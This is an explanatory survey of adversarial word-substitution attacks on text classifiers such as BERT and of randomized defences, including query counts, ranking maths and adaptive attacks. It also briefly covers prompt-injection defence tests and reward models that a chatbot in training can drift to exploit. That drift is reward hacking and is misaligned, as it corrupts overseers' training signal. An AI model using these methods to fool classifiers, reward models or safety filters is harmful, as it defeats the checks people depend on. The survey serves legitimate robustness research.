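# Randomized defences against adversarial text attacks, and how to test them

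## Adversarial text and three ways of testing a defence

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or legitimate for an e-mail. Small changes in wording that a human reader would hardly notice can make it choose the wrong class. Automated attacks find these changes by submitting one variant of a text after another and recording the classifier's responses. To mislead the attacker's search, a randomized defence makes the responses vary by chance, for instance by swapping a few words at random before the classifier processes the text. How much protection this appears to give depends heavily on the test.

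Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks of modest size, such as BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers train further on labelled examples of their own task. For each class c the network computes a raw number, the logit l_c. The softmax function then turns the logits into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to one:

P(c | x) = exp(l_c) / Σ_i exp(l_i)

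The class with the highest score is the prediction. A hostile film review might get 0.97 for negative and 0.03 for positive.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The paper's attack, TextFooler, replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". This changed the classifier's label from negative to positive, although no reader would think the reviewer had enjoyed the film. A text altered in this way is an adversarial example. The victim model is the model under attack, together with any defence around it.

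Such models remain in use alongside chatbots. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) lists spam filters and financial fraud detection among the applications at risk. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) extends the problem to rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and to reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during its training. These models output a score rather than a class, so an attack succeeds when an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one or a bad answer outscores a good one. A reward model can also be fooled without a human attacker, because the chatbot in training can drift towards answers that score higher than they deserve.

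### The attacker's problem

Write F(X) for the class that the victim model assigns to a text X. The attacker wants an altered text X′ such that

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and d(X, X′) ≤ σ,

where d is some measure of the distance between the two texts and σ is the limit. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, state the problem in this form. Jin and colleagues use the mirror image, a similarity that must stay above a threshold.

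For images, d is easy to define by adding up the differences between pixel values. Text has no equally natural distance, because a tiny edit such as inserting "not" before "happy" can reverse the meaning. Researchers therefore combine several approximate measures, such as the share of words changed, the number of character edits, and the similarity between two vectors that a separate model computes to represent the sentences. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) uses a benchmark in which an attacker may change at most 30% of the words in a news item (44 words on average) or 10% in a long film review (208 words). The attacker must also keep the sentence similarity at 0.84 or above and may choose from at most 50 synonyms for each word.

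These limits greatly affect the results. When Jin and colleagues dropped their similarity check, BERT's accuracy on short film reviews under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. Wang and colleagues tightened the limits by training a detector to recognise adversarial text and accepting only examples it missed. TextFooler's success rate on the same collection of reviews then fell from 80.4% to 39.8%. Even with the ordinary limits, human raters in Jin and colleagues' check gave the original and altered reviews the same label only 92% of the time, so the attack may have changed the meaning as well as the prediction in up to 8% of cases.

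Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which words the prediction depends on. A score-based attacker can only submit texts and read the confidence scores. TextFooler is an attack of this kind, and it uses the scores to choose which words to try first. A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class, so it cannot distinguish a change that almost flipped the prediction from one that did nothing. Randomized defences mostly target score-based attackers, whose search relies on small differences between scores.

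The changes can be to characters, words or whole sentences. Wang and colleagues show all three on one favourable review, which praised a film's "easygoing blend of comedy and romance". The character-level attack DeepWordBug misspelled "blend" as "blsend". TextFooler substituted supposed synonyms to produce "mixtures of mockery and ballad", which changes the meaning. SCPN, a paraphrasing attack, rewrote the whole statement as a question. Each version changed the prediction from positive to negative.

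### What the numbers measure

Clean accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly before any attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that it still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of texts the model initially classified correctly that it misclassifies after the attack, so its denominator is smaller.

Li and colleagues' figures for an undefended BERT on news items show how the measures fit together. Its clean accuracy was 94.5%, so out of 1,000 items it would get 945 right. Under TextFooler the accuracy was 19.1%, or 191 items. The attack therefore spoiled 754 of the 945, a success rate of 79.8%. (Li and colleagues report 79.6%; a gap of that size would arise if the items they attacked were a sample with a slightly different clean accuracy.) In general,

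attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy).

Because the attack success rate is divided by clean accuracy, it can rank models differently from accuracy under attack. Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 45% under attack and another's falls from 80% to 40%. The attack succeeds against 53% of the first model's correct answers and 50% of the second's, yet the first model gets more texts right both before and during the attack. A success rate reported without clean accuracy can therefore mislead, as Wang and Lin (2025) also warn in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*.

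The query count is the average number of times the attack requests an output from the victim model. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler needed 317 queries per news item against the undefended BERT and 405 against a BERT trained on data that included adversarial examples. The count grows with the length of the text. Jin and colleagues recorded 166 queries for reviews averaging 20 words and 1,134 for reviews averaging 215. Definitions also vary, since Li and colleagues average over the attacker's queries in general, whereas Wang and Lin count the queries needed for a success.

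Testers usually set a query budget, which limits how many times an attack can query the model. Li and colleagues allow 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news item. Tamber and colleagues found that models could look misleadingly robust when the attacker had a smaller budget. They let their word-swapping attacks score 256 candidate texts at each of up to 512 steps, for a maximum of roughly 131,000.

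### Static, dynamic and adaptive tests

None of these measures specifies where the adversarial examples come from, although their source matters more than almost anything else. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explicitly distinguished two procedures for text. Earlier papers had used one or the other, some without stating which, and Si and colleagues had to e-mail several authors to find out.

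In what they call "Static Attack Evaluation", the tester attacks the original model once and tests every new model on the same altered texts. In "Targeted Attack Evaluation", the tester runs the attack afresh against each model. They label these procedures "static" and "dynamic" in their results table. "Dynamic" is clearer, because a targeted attack more often means one that aims at a particular wrong class, but *Robust Text Classification* (2023) keeps "targeted".

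They used no defence in their experiment. They trained BERT to judge the sentiment of sentences from film reviews, attacked it with TextFooler, and stored the altered texts. The model scored 5.66% on them. Then they trained the same network on the same data with a new random seed, which changes only chance details of the training. The new model scored 45.36% on the stored texts, but 3.46% when they ran TextFooler against it directly. On longer reviews the gap was wider, 76.64% against 1.64%. A static test would therefore have shown a gain of about forty points or more from changing only the random seed.

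The likely reason is that an attack stops as soon as it fools its target model, so the altered text fits that model's particular weaknesses. Jin and colleagues had already seen a similar effect when BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the long film reviews that had fooled a simpler network. A real defence can also benefit from this effect. In Si and colleagues' tests, a BERT trained on adversarial examples did well on stored texts but reached only 9.01% when TextFooler attacked it directly.

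A static evaluation doesn't show what an attacker could find by querying the defended model. A dynamic attack does, because the defence is active for every query, but it has a different limitation. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limitation. One of the defences it examines, DDi-AT, trains a classifier against worst-case disturbances of the vectors that represent its words. DDi-AT interferes with the same signal that randomized defences are meant to spoil, although it involves no randomness when answering queries. The model was DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and the texts were short film reviews. Clean accuracy was 88.96% without the defence and 87.90% with it. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent.

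| Attack | No defence | DDi-AT, static | DDi-AT, dynamic | DDi-AT, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (words) | 17.82 | 52.47 | 56.54 | 18.36 |
| PWWS (words) | 20.42 | 50.00 | 61.07 | 23.08 |
| BAE (words) | 31.39 | 48.91 | 39.18 | 31.80 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 20.11 | 48.53 | 66.73 | 22.89 |

DDi-AT scored 52.47% on stored TextFooler examples made against the undefended model and 56.54% in the dynamic test, about three times the undefended model's accuracy. The dynamic score is the stronger evidence, because Si and colleagues' result gives reason to discount the first figure.

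Oddly, for three of the four attacks, searching for adversarial texts against the defended model did less damage than reusing texts made for a different model. An attacker with direct access could always have fallen back on the reused texts, so the search must have been failing. A dynamic attack that uses an unchanged search procedure therefore cannot show whether a model has few adversarial examples or the procedure fails to find them.

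A normalization step in training had made the DDi-AT model extremely overconfident, with an average score of 99.97% for the predicted class. Removing a word barely changed that score, so the attack had almost no information to guide its search. Raina and colleagues reproduced the effect without defensive training by dividing the undefended model's logits by a small constant, called a temperature, before the softmax. This pushes the top score towards 100% without changing any prediction. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.82% to 54.35%. The attack's new ranking of the words in a text correlated only weakly with its original ranking (average rank correlation 0.29).

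An adaptive attack is a dynamic attack redesigned with knowledge of how the defence works. To attack an overconfident model, the attacker picks a new temperature that brings the confidence scores back to a sensible range on some labelled reviews, runs TextFooler on the rescaled scores, and submits the resulting texts to the real model. Dividing all the logits by the same positive temperature never changes which is the largest, so a text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. This attack reduced DDi-AT's accuracy to 18.36%. The difference from the undefended model's 17.82% is well within the spread of about three points between training runs. On this evidence, nearly all of DDi-AT's apparent protection against TextFooler came from its overconfident scores disrupting the attack.

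Raina and colleagues' adaptive attacker needs the logits and a set of labelled reviews, and an attacker who sees only rounded scores might not manage the same recovery. An adaptive test also covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try, so the accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the accuracy against the best possible attacker under the same rules. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the prediction.

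The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks has since appeared in tests of defences against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a language-model agent will process. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that several defences cut the success rate of fixed attack strings to single-digit percentages or zero, but that newly generated injections recovered a nontrivial success rate against most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports low success rates for both kinds of attack against its own defence on the model Qwen3-4B, with an average of 2.90% for fixed attacks held out from training and 7.50% for the most effective adaptive attack. In a few of *AutoDojo*'s comparisons, mostly against defences that were already weak, the generated injections did worse than the fixed strings.

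## How an attack ranks words and replaces them

An attacker cannot try every altered version of a text. If each of W words has T permitted substitutes, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). A 20-word review with 50 synonyms per word has about 10^34. Many score-based attacks therefore estimate how much each word contributes to the prediction, then change words one at a time, starting with the most influential.

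### The two stages

Write f_y(x) for the victim's confidence in the correct class y when it reads the text x. The importance score of word i is the fall in that confidence when the word disappears:

I_i = f_y(x) − f_y(x without word i)

To rank a word, TextFooler deletes it and measures how far the confidence score of the predicted class falls. If the deletion changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score to the fall in the old one's. With only two classes these amounts are equal, so the word's ranking score is twice the fall. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) instead replaces the word with a placeholder for a hidden word, so the other words keep their positions, and measures the fall in the logit.

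The attack sorts the words by importance score and takes them in that order. For each word it needs a list of candidate replacements. TextFooler looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms in a table of word vectors and discards those with the wrong part of speech or too great an effect on the sentence's meaning. BERT-Attack gets its candidates from a second copy of BERT, which predicts words that would fit the position in context. Either way, the attack tries the candidates in the text and keeps the one that hurts the correct class most. In outline, TextFooler runs as follows:

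```
score the intact text x
for each word i:
    I_i = f_y(x) - f_y(x without word i)
sort the words by I_i, highest first, and drop stop words ("the", "when")
for each word i in that order:
    score the current text with each permitted substitute for word i
    if any substitute changes the predicted class:
        use the one closest in meaning and stop: success
    otherwise keep the substitute with the lowest f_y,
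        provided it lowers f_y at all
stop: failure
```

Ranking n words takes n + 1 queries, one for the intact text and one for each deletion. Replacement adds one query per permitted substitute for every word the attack reaches. If it reaches k words, with c_1, c_2, …, c_k substitutes, the total is

n + 1 + c_1 + c_2 + … + c_k.

The share of queries used for ranking varies a lot. Jin and colleagues recorded 166 queries on 20-word film reviews, and ranking accounts for only about 21 of them. BERT-Attack used 454 queries on reviews averaging 215 words, so ranking took nearly half. On the same collection, TextFooler used 1,134 queries, changed more words (6.1% against BERT-Attack's 4.4%) and left the classifier slightly more accurate (13.6% against 11.4%).

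### A worked sentence

In this example with invented scores, the attacker targets the review "A tedious film with painfully weak dialogue", whose correct class is negative. The victim model gives the intact review a score of 0.95 for negative. The attacker then deletes each word in turn.

| Deleted word | Score for negative | Importance score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.00 | stop word |
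| tedious | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 | 5 |
| with | 0.95 | 0.00 | stop word |
| painfully | 0.90 | 0.05 | 3 |
| weak | 0.79 | 0.16 | 2 |
| dialogue | 0.92 | 0.03 | 4 |

That makes eight queries. The attack starts with "tedious" and tries three substitutes: "monotonous" gives 0.90, "wearying" 0.77 and "plodding" 0.66. None brings the score below 0.5, where the label would change, so the attack keeps "plodding" and moves on to "weak". For that word, "poor" gives 0.70, "feeble" 0.58 and "flimsy" 0.44. "Flimsy" changes the label to positive, so the attack stops after 14 queries and two replacements. The text is now "A plodding film with painfully flimsy dialogue".

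Suppose the attacker had skipped the ranking and tried the five content words in random order, again with three substitutes each, and that the label changes only once both "tedious" and "weak" are replaced. The later of the two comes fourth on average, so the attack would use 13 queries (one for the intact text and twelve for substitutes), one fewer than before. But it might have changed four words instead of two. On a short text, then, ranking can use about as many queries as it saves, and its benefit is that the attack changes fewer words.

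The ranking can also miss the best combination of words to replace, because it measures each word's effect while all the others are still in place. *CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) gives the example of "or doing last year's taxes with your ex-wife", which a small neural network classified with confidence 0.96. Hiding "taxes" reduced this to 0.71, hiding "year's" to 0.84 and hiding "ex-wife" to 0.88. Hiding the two top-ranked words, "taxes" and "year's", left the confidence at 0.62, but hiding "taxes" and "ex-wife" reduced it to 0.49 and changed the label. Ranking the remaining words again after every change can help. In Chen and Liu's tests, this raised the average success rate from 67% to 78%, but also raised the average number of queries from 102 to 253.

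### PWWS and TextBugger

A word can matter a great deal to the classifier and still have no useful substitute. PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, deals with this by choosing substitutes before it settles the order. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, first find the best substitute for every word in the text and record the fall in confidence it causes, ΔP_i. They also measure the word's saliency S_i, which is the importance score with the word replaced by an "unknown" marker. The order then follows the product

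H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i.

The saliency usually has less influence here than the name suggests. In the worked sentence the largest saliency would be 0.24 and the smallest 0, so the largest softmax weight would be only e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 times the smallest, and the order would depend mostly on the measured effect of the substitutes. Measuring those effects takes many queries. With three substitutes for each of the five content words, PWWS would make 23 queries before its first replacement, against 11 for TextFooler (eight for the ranking and three for the substitutes for "tedious").

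*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) instead reduces the work on long documents by ranking sentences before words. It sends each sentence to the classifier separately, drops those whose label differs from the document's, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence. It then ranks the words one sentence at a time, so if the attack succeeds early, most of the document's words are never scored. For each word, it tries five small edits (inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a lookalike character, or substituting a similar word) and keeps the most damaging one.

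### Searches that depend less on a ranking

An attacker with the model's parameters can rank words by gradient instead of deleting them one by one. The gradient of the model's loss shows how sensitive its error is to a small change in each word's vector, and it gives a score for every word after one forward and one backward pass through the network. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, used this to produce adversarial examples quickly for training. Switching TextFooler from deletion to gradients cut the time for attacking 1,000 long film reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760. However, deletion or masking did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 comparisons that Yoo and colleagues counted.

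Genetic search and particle swarm search do not change words in a fixed order. They keep a population of altered texts, change words in each, combine the promising ones and repeat. Yoo and colleagues used populations of 60 for at most 20 rounds. Both methods still use the confidence scores to identify promising texts, and they can require a great many queries. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with a strict limit on synonyms, swarm search fooled BERT on 47.2% of texts, using 20,279 queries per success. TextFooler-style ranking fooled it on 33.7%, using 189 queries per success. Beam search, which keeps the best few texts at each step and considers every position again, fooled it on 42.7%, using 5,546 queries per success.

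Label-only attacks have no scores to rank with. Liu, Xu and colleagues, in *SSPAttack*, work backwards: they swap in random synonyms until the label changes, then restore as many original words as they can without losing the error. Next they move the remaining substitutes closer in meaning to the words they replaced. The order for this last step comes from the distance between the two words' vectors, which costs no queries, and the attacker draws positions at random, favouring those where the substitute lies furthest from the original. (Against a randomized victim, the same text may get a different label on the next query, which makes every one of these checks less certain.)

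On long film reviews, the random first step alone cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 0.1%. The rest of the search made the edits smaller, and the final texts differed from the originals in 2.5% of their words. So, at least on texts this long, an attack can find an error without ranking words by importance.

### How much the order matters

Published comparisons with random order seem to disagree widely about how much the ranking matters. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with random selection and held the share of changed words fixed. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on short film reviews, and from 12.5% to 80.8% on news items. By that measure, most of the attack's effect comes from the ranking. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect when they tested BERT-Attack on pairs of sentences where the model must judge whether one follows from the other. Accuracy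 was 7.9% with the most important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important first. Even the least effective order 
cut accuracy far below the 85.1% that BERT scored before the attack.

Ren and colleagues compared different orders for replacing words, always using the best substitute for each word. Across six pairings of classifier and dataset, ordering by saliency beat reading order in three, lost in two and tied in one. PWWS beat both in all six. Against one network on long film reviews, attacking in reading order cut accuracy to 10.0%, saliency order to 9.6% and PWWS to 5.5%. PWWS changed only 3.8% of the words, while the others changed about 15%. PWWS also considers the effect of each substitute, which evidently helped more than knowing how much the classifier relied on the original word.

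Yoo and colleagues made the broadest comparison, keeping everything but the search fixed. Their results for BERT are below, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. "Ranked" means ranked by deletion, and the three sources of synonyms are a table of word vectors and two dictionaries, HowNet and WordNet.

| Texts | Source of synonyms | Success, ranked | Success, random order |
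|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Word vectors | 33.7% (189) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp reviews | HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp reviews | WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 53.9% (118) |
| Short film reviews | Word vectors | 17.0% (29) | 17.6% (12) |
| Short film reviews | HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 48.8% (49) |
| Short film reviews | WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 53.4% (24) |

Ranking the words gained 19.6 percentage points over random order in one row and lost 0.6 in another, and random order always used fewer queries. The difference from Jin and colleagues' result probably comes from the limits on the attack. When an attack can change only a fixed share of words, each swap of an unimportant word leaves fewer swaps for the important ones. Yoo and colleagues set no such limit, so an attack in random order could continue until it reached the words that mattered. They did require the altered text to stay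 close to the original, which may explain why order still mattered when HowNet supplied many substitutes, since ineffective early swaps use up some of the permitted change.

If a defence spoils only the attacker's word ranking, the attacker can still replace words in random order, so the defence can gain no more than the difference between the two columns. That difference is sometimes zero under Yoo and colleagues' rules, but it could be more than 50 points under a tight limit on the number of changed words.

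In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benchmark was hiding differences between searches. Under its strictest synonym rule, words in the vector table had an average of only 0.72 permitted neighbours, or 2.63 among words that had any, so different searches end up trying much the same texts. When they removed every constraint in tests on short film reviews, nearly all the searches succeeded, with rates of 99.8% for ranked order and 99.6% for random order. Ranking reduced the share of words changed from 20.2% to 16.4%, and this time it also reduced the number of queries, from 173 to 148.

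One baseline weakened the replacement stage too. It took the words in random order and tried a single random substitute for each, keeping it if the score improved. Its success rate was 68.3%, and it changed half the words. With repeated passes, the same method reached 98.7% with only 16 queries on average, but it still changed 37.5% of the words, and without any check on meaning, many of those texts would hardly count as the same review. Comparing several substitutes at each position therefore seems to have contributed more to success than the order of the positions, at least in this unconstrained setting. The attack uses the victim model's scores both to rank words and to choose substitutes, so a defence that disturbs those scores can interfere with the attack even where ranking adds little.

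### Rankings made in advance

Attacks usually rank words from scratch for each text, even though words such as "dumb" or "brilliant" tend to matter wherever they occur. Chen and Liu's CRank scores a word once, by placing it among six meaningless placeholders, and reuses the score in every later text that contains the word. Averaged over three datasets, this cut the queries per success from 102 to 25 and lowered the success rate only from 66.9% to 65.9%. The success rate fell from 73.2% to 62.8% on long film reviews but rose from 51.5% to 59.4% on news items. Chen and Liu attacked two small networks of older types by misspelling words or inserting unusual characters, so the result may not carry over to synonym attacks on BERT.

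Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, prepare the substitutions in advance, as well as the ranking of words. For each of the 200 most common content words in a collection of film reviews, they attack 100 reviews with a modified TextFooler and record which swaps change the label. They score each swap by the fall in confidence it causes, its weight in a simple model fitted to the classifier's behaviour, and how often it worked, with a penalty for altering the meaning. This produces two dictionaries of swaps, one for making positive reviews look negative and one for the reverse. To attack a new review, the program looks up the best swaps, applies them until the label changes, and undoes any that were unnecessary.

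Against a BERT trained on 1,000 film reviews, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27.5 queries. Its closest competitor, E2A, needed 39.3. E2A learns which words matter from a separate collection of texts but doesn't rank the replacements. The 27.5 figure excludes the many queries needed for the dictionaries, so the attack saves queries overall only when it is used many times. Human readers gave the altered reviews their original label about 96% of the time, but rated their similarity to the originals at 3.6 out of 5 and often called them clunky.

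Query counts from different papers are hard to compare. Enhos and colleagues report 107 queries for TextFooler on long film reviews, while Jin and colleagues reported 1,134 for reviews from the same source. The comparison with E2A is more reliable because both figures come from the same experiment.

The dictionaries also worked on models other than the one that produced them. When Enhos and colleagues built them on a similar model, without first attacking the victim, the success rate against BERT was 97.7% with 31 queries. Dictionaries built on BERT fooled a small convolutional network 96.8% of the time with 35 queries. An attacker who prepares in this way has an order for replacing words and a list of swaps before the first query, so noise in the victim's answers can affect only the checks on whether the label has changed.

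## What random noise does to the ranking

A randomized defence is more likely to change an attack's ranking of words when the scores vary more between queries, relative to the gaps between the words' importance scores. Suppose that each returned score equals the true score plus a random error, drawn anew for each query from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s.

### How often two words swap places

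TextFooler scores the intact text once and each shortened text once. If e_0 is the error on the intact text and e_i is the error on the text without word i, the attacker observes the importance score

I_i + e_0 − e_i.

The error e_0 raises or lowers every word's importance score by the same amount, so it cannot change their order. Now take two words, a and b, and let the true importance score of a be higher by D. The observed difference is D − e_a + e_b. The two errors are independent and each has variance s², so the difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation s√2. The words swap places when the difference comes out negative, which happens with probability

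P(swap) = Φ(−D / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the gap equals the noise (D = s), this is about 24%. If the attacker scored the intact text again for every word, e_0 would no longer cancel and the figure would rise to 31%.

An attacker can reduce the noise by sending each shortened text k times and taking the mean score. The standard deviation of each error then falls to s/√k, and the swap probability becomes Φ(−D√k / (s√2)).

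| Gap D between the words | Swap, single queries | Swap, 4 repeats | Repeats needed for under 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 43% | 36% | 174 |
| 0.5 s | 36% | 24% | 44 |
| s | 24% | 8% | 11 |
| 2 s | 8% | 0.2% | 3 |
| 3 s | 2% | under 0.01% | 2 |

Halving the gap in importance between two words quadruples the number of repeats needed to rank them. Averaging therefore separates important words from unimportant ones with fairly few repeats, but it needs a great many to sort words that matter about equally. The attacker loses little by leaving those words unsorted.

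In Chen and Liu's example about last year's taxes, the importance scores were 0.25 for "taxes", 0.12 for "year's" and 0.08 for "ex-wife". With noise of s = 0.05, "taxes" and "year's" would swap ranks about 3% of the time, and "year's" and "ex-wife" about 29% of the time. The more likely swap would have helped the attacker, because "taxes" and "ex-wife" were the better pair to hide.

### The query bill for a 40-word text

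Ranking 40 words takes 41 queries without averaging. Averaging over 11 repeats per word raises this to 40 × 11 + 1 = 441, since the intact text needs only one query. That is still well within the limit of 2,000 queries set by Li and colleagues' benchmark, which allows 50 per word.

The replacement stage takes many more queries. If the attacker may change 12 words (30% of the text) and tries 50 substitutes for each, they need 600 queries without averaging, or 6,600 if each query is run 11 times.

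| What the attacker averages | Ranking | Replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 | 600 | 641 |
| The ranking only | 441 | 600 | 1,041 |
| Both stages | 441 | 6,600 | 7,041 |

These are worst cases, because most words have fewer than 50 permitted substitutes and a successful attack stops early. The attacker can also save queries by ranking all the words once and then repeating the queries only for those at the top. Ten more queries for each of the top 12 words would bring the total for ranking to 161.

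With 11 repeats, the chance of getting a single comparison wrong falls below 1%, but a ranking involves many comparisons. Suppose one word's true importance score is s higher than those of the other 39 words, which are all equal. With single queries, the most important word ranks first only about 15% of the time, because noise has to push just one of the other 39 scores above it. With 11 repeats, it ranks first about 85% of the time.

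### Luck among the substitutes

The substitute with the lowest observed score for the correct class may be the most damaging, but noise may also have lowered its score. If 50 substitutes are equally good, the lowest of their 50 scores will on average be about 2.25 s below the true value, where s is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. The average gap is 0.85 s with three substitutes and 1.54 s with ten. Averaging 11 repeated scores for each substitute reduces the gap for 50 substitutes to 0.68 s.

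TextFooler changes a word only if the best substitute lowers the score. With 50 useless substitutes, noise will almost always make at least one appear to do so. Choosing among equally good substitutes does no harm in itself, but changing the word uses up part of the attack's permitted changes and gains it nothing.

A lucky score can also block later progress. Suppose the attack records a score that is about 2.25 s too low as its new benchmark, then moves on to a word with only five substitutes. The luckiest of five scores is on average only 1.16 s too low, so a real improvement smaller than about 1.1 s will usually score worse than the benchmark, and the attack will reject it.

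If one substitute really is better than 49 equal rivals by s, it wins only about 13% of the time.

### The AdvFooler theorem

The calculations so far take s as given. When a defence adds noise inside the network, s depends on the network and the text. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) analyses this dependence for AdvFooler, a defence that adds Gaussian noise to a classifier's hidden vectors at every query.

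Split the network into two parts, so that f = g ∘ h. The part h turns the text x into a hidden vector h(x), and g turns that vector into logits. The defence adds a random vector v whose components are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance ν. If ν is small, the logit of the correct class y is approximately linear in the noise:

g_y(h(x) + v) ≈ g_y(h(x)) + ∇g_y(h(x)) · v.

The attacker subtracts the logit of the shortened text x̃ from that of the intact text. The two queries receive independent noise vectors, v_1 and v_2, so the new importance score is

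I_new ≈ I + ∇g_y(h(x)) · v_1 − ∇g_y(h(x̃)) · v_2.

A weighted sum of independent normal variables is also normal, and its variance is ν times the sum of the squared weights. The new importance score therefore follows a normal distribution with mean I and variance

ν ( ‖∇g_y(h(x))‖² + ‖∇g_y(h(x̃))‖² ).

Theorem 3.1 in the paper has the same form but omits the squares, both in the statement and in the proof. Rescaling the logits shows that the squares are necessary. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies their noise by 10 and its variance by 100, but the printed formula multiplies the variance by only 10. With the squares included, importance scores still become noisier when the defence adds more noise or when the logit is more sensitive to the hidden vector. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues,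 2023), a related paper on images by several of the same authors, uses the squared norm.

The theorem describes one importance score at a time and overstates the noise that matters for ranking. If the attacker scores the intact text once, the term with v_1 is common to all words and cancels. Two words whose true scores differ by D then swap with probability

Φ( −D / √( ν‖∇g_y(h(x_a))‖² + ν‖∇g_y(h(x_b))‖² ) ),

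where x_a and x_b are the texts without word a and without word b. This is the earlier formula with a separate noise level for each shortened text. In one news item from Hoang and colleagues, the noise moved the top rank from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

The linear approximation also implies that the noise leaves the mean logit unchanged. The next term in the expansion adds a shift of about ν/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of g_y. The standard deviation grows with √ν and the shift with ν, so for very small noise the shift hardly matters. Averaging reduces the standard deviation but not the shift.

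### What averaging recovers

Shifts in the mean score matter much more when a defence changes words at random. Hiding or replacing a word is a large, discrete change, so the score jumps between a few values instead of varying smoothly around the original one. In Hoang and colleagues' measurements on news items, two such defences changed the classifier's loss far more than AdvFooler's noise did.

An invented example shows what random noise does to a ranking. A review calls a film "dull, boring and overlong", and the classifier's score for negative is 0.95. "Dull" and "boring" provide the same evidence, so removing either one lowers the score only to 0.93, while removing "overlong" lowers it to 0.85. Removing both "dull" and "boring" lowers it to 0.30. If only "dull" or only "boring" is left of the three, the score is 0.80. "Overlong" therefore ranks first for the original classifier, with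 an importance score of 0.10 against 0.02 for each of the others.

Suppose a defence hides one of these words at random before each classification. The mean score of the intact review becomes (0.93 + 0.93 + 0.85) / 3 ≈ 0.90. If the attacker deletes "dull", the defence hides either "boring" or "overlong", and the score is either 0.30 or 0.80, with a mean of 0.55. If the attacker deletes "overlong", the score is 0.80 whichever word the defence hides. The importance scores are now 0.35 for "dull" and "boring" and 0.10 for "overlong", so the order has reversed. Averaging over more queries won't recover the original order, because the averages converge on these new scores.

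The averaged ranking can still help the attacker, because the target is the randomized model. For that model, "dull" and "boring" are the words to change first. The attacker also learns from the ranking that either word can support the prediction when the other is missing, which they wouldn't learn by deleting words one at a time from the original model's input.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, argue that averaging cannot recover an image classifier's original output because the noise shifts the mean. One of their examples is F(x) = xᵀx, the sum of the squared inputs. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to each of d inputs raises the mean of F(x) by dσ², which is about 15 for an image with 150,528 values and σ = 0.01. But the rise is the same for every x, so it cancels when an attacker compares two outputs, just as e_0 does.

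Their other example is more relevant to ranking. A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Adding noise of standard deviation τ to an input of zero raises the mean output from zero to 0.40τ, but the same noise hardly changes the mean output when the input is several τ above zero. A shift that differs between inputs can change their order.

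Some defences change texts' mean scores without changing their order. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) propose multiplying all the logits by one random positive number, drawn afresh for each query. This never changes the predicted class, but it can change which of two texts scores higher. Suppose there are two classes, and two texts originally score 0.71 and 0.79 for the correct one. With factors drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, their order would swap about 32% of the time. With two classes, averaging over all factors recovers the original ranking, because any given factor applied to both texts keeps the higher-scoring one ahead. Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on images, and acknowledge that enough repeated queries could remove its effect.

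### The ratio of the two noises

Most of the theory about noise and queries comes from image classifiers. There the attacker adds a small random change to all the pixels and checks whether it lowers the loss f, usually the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study a defence that adds Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. If the attacker's step has size μ and direction u, and the defence adds noise of size ν, the attacker observes

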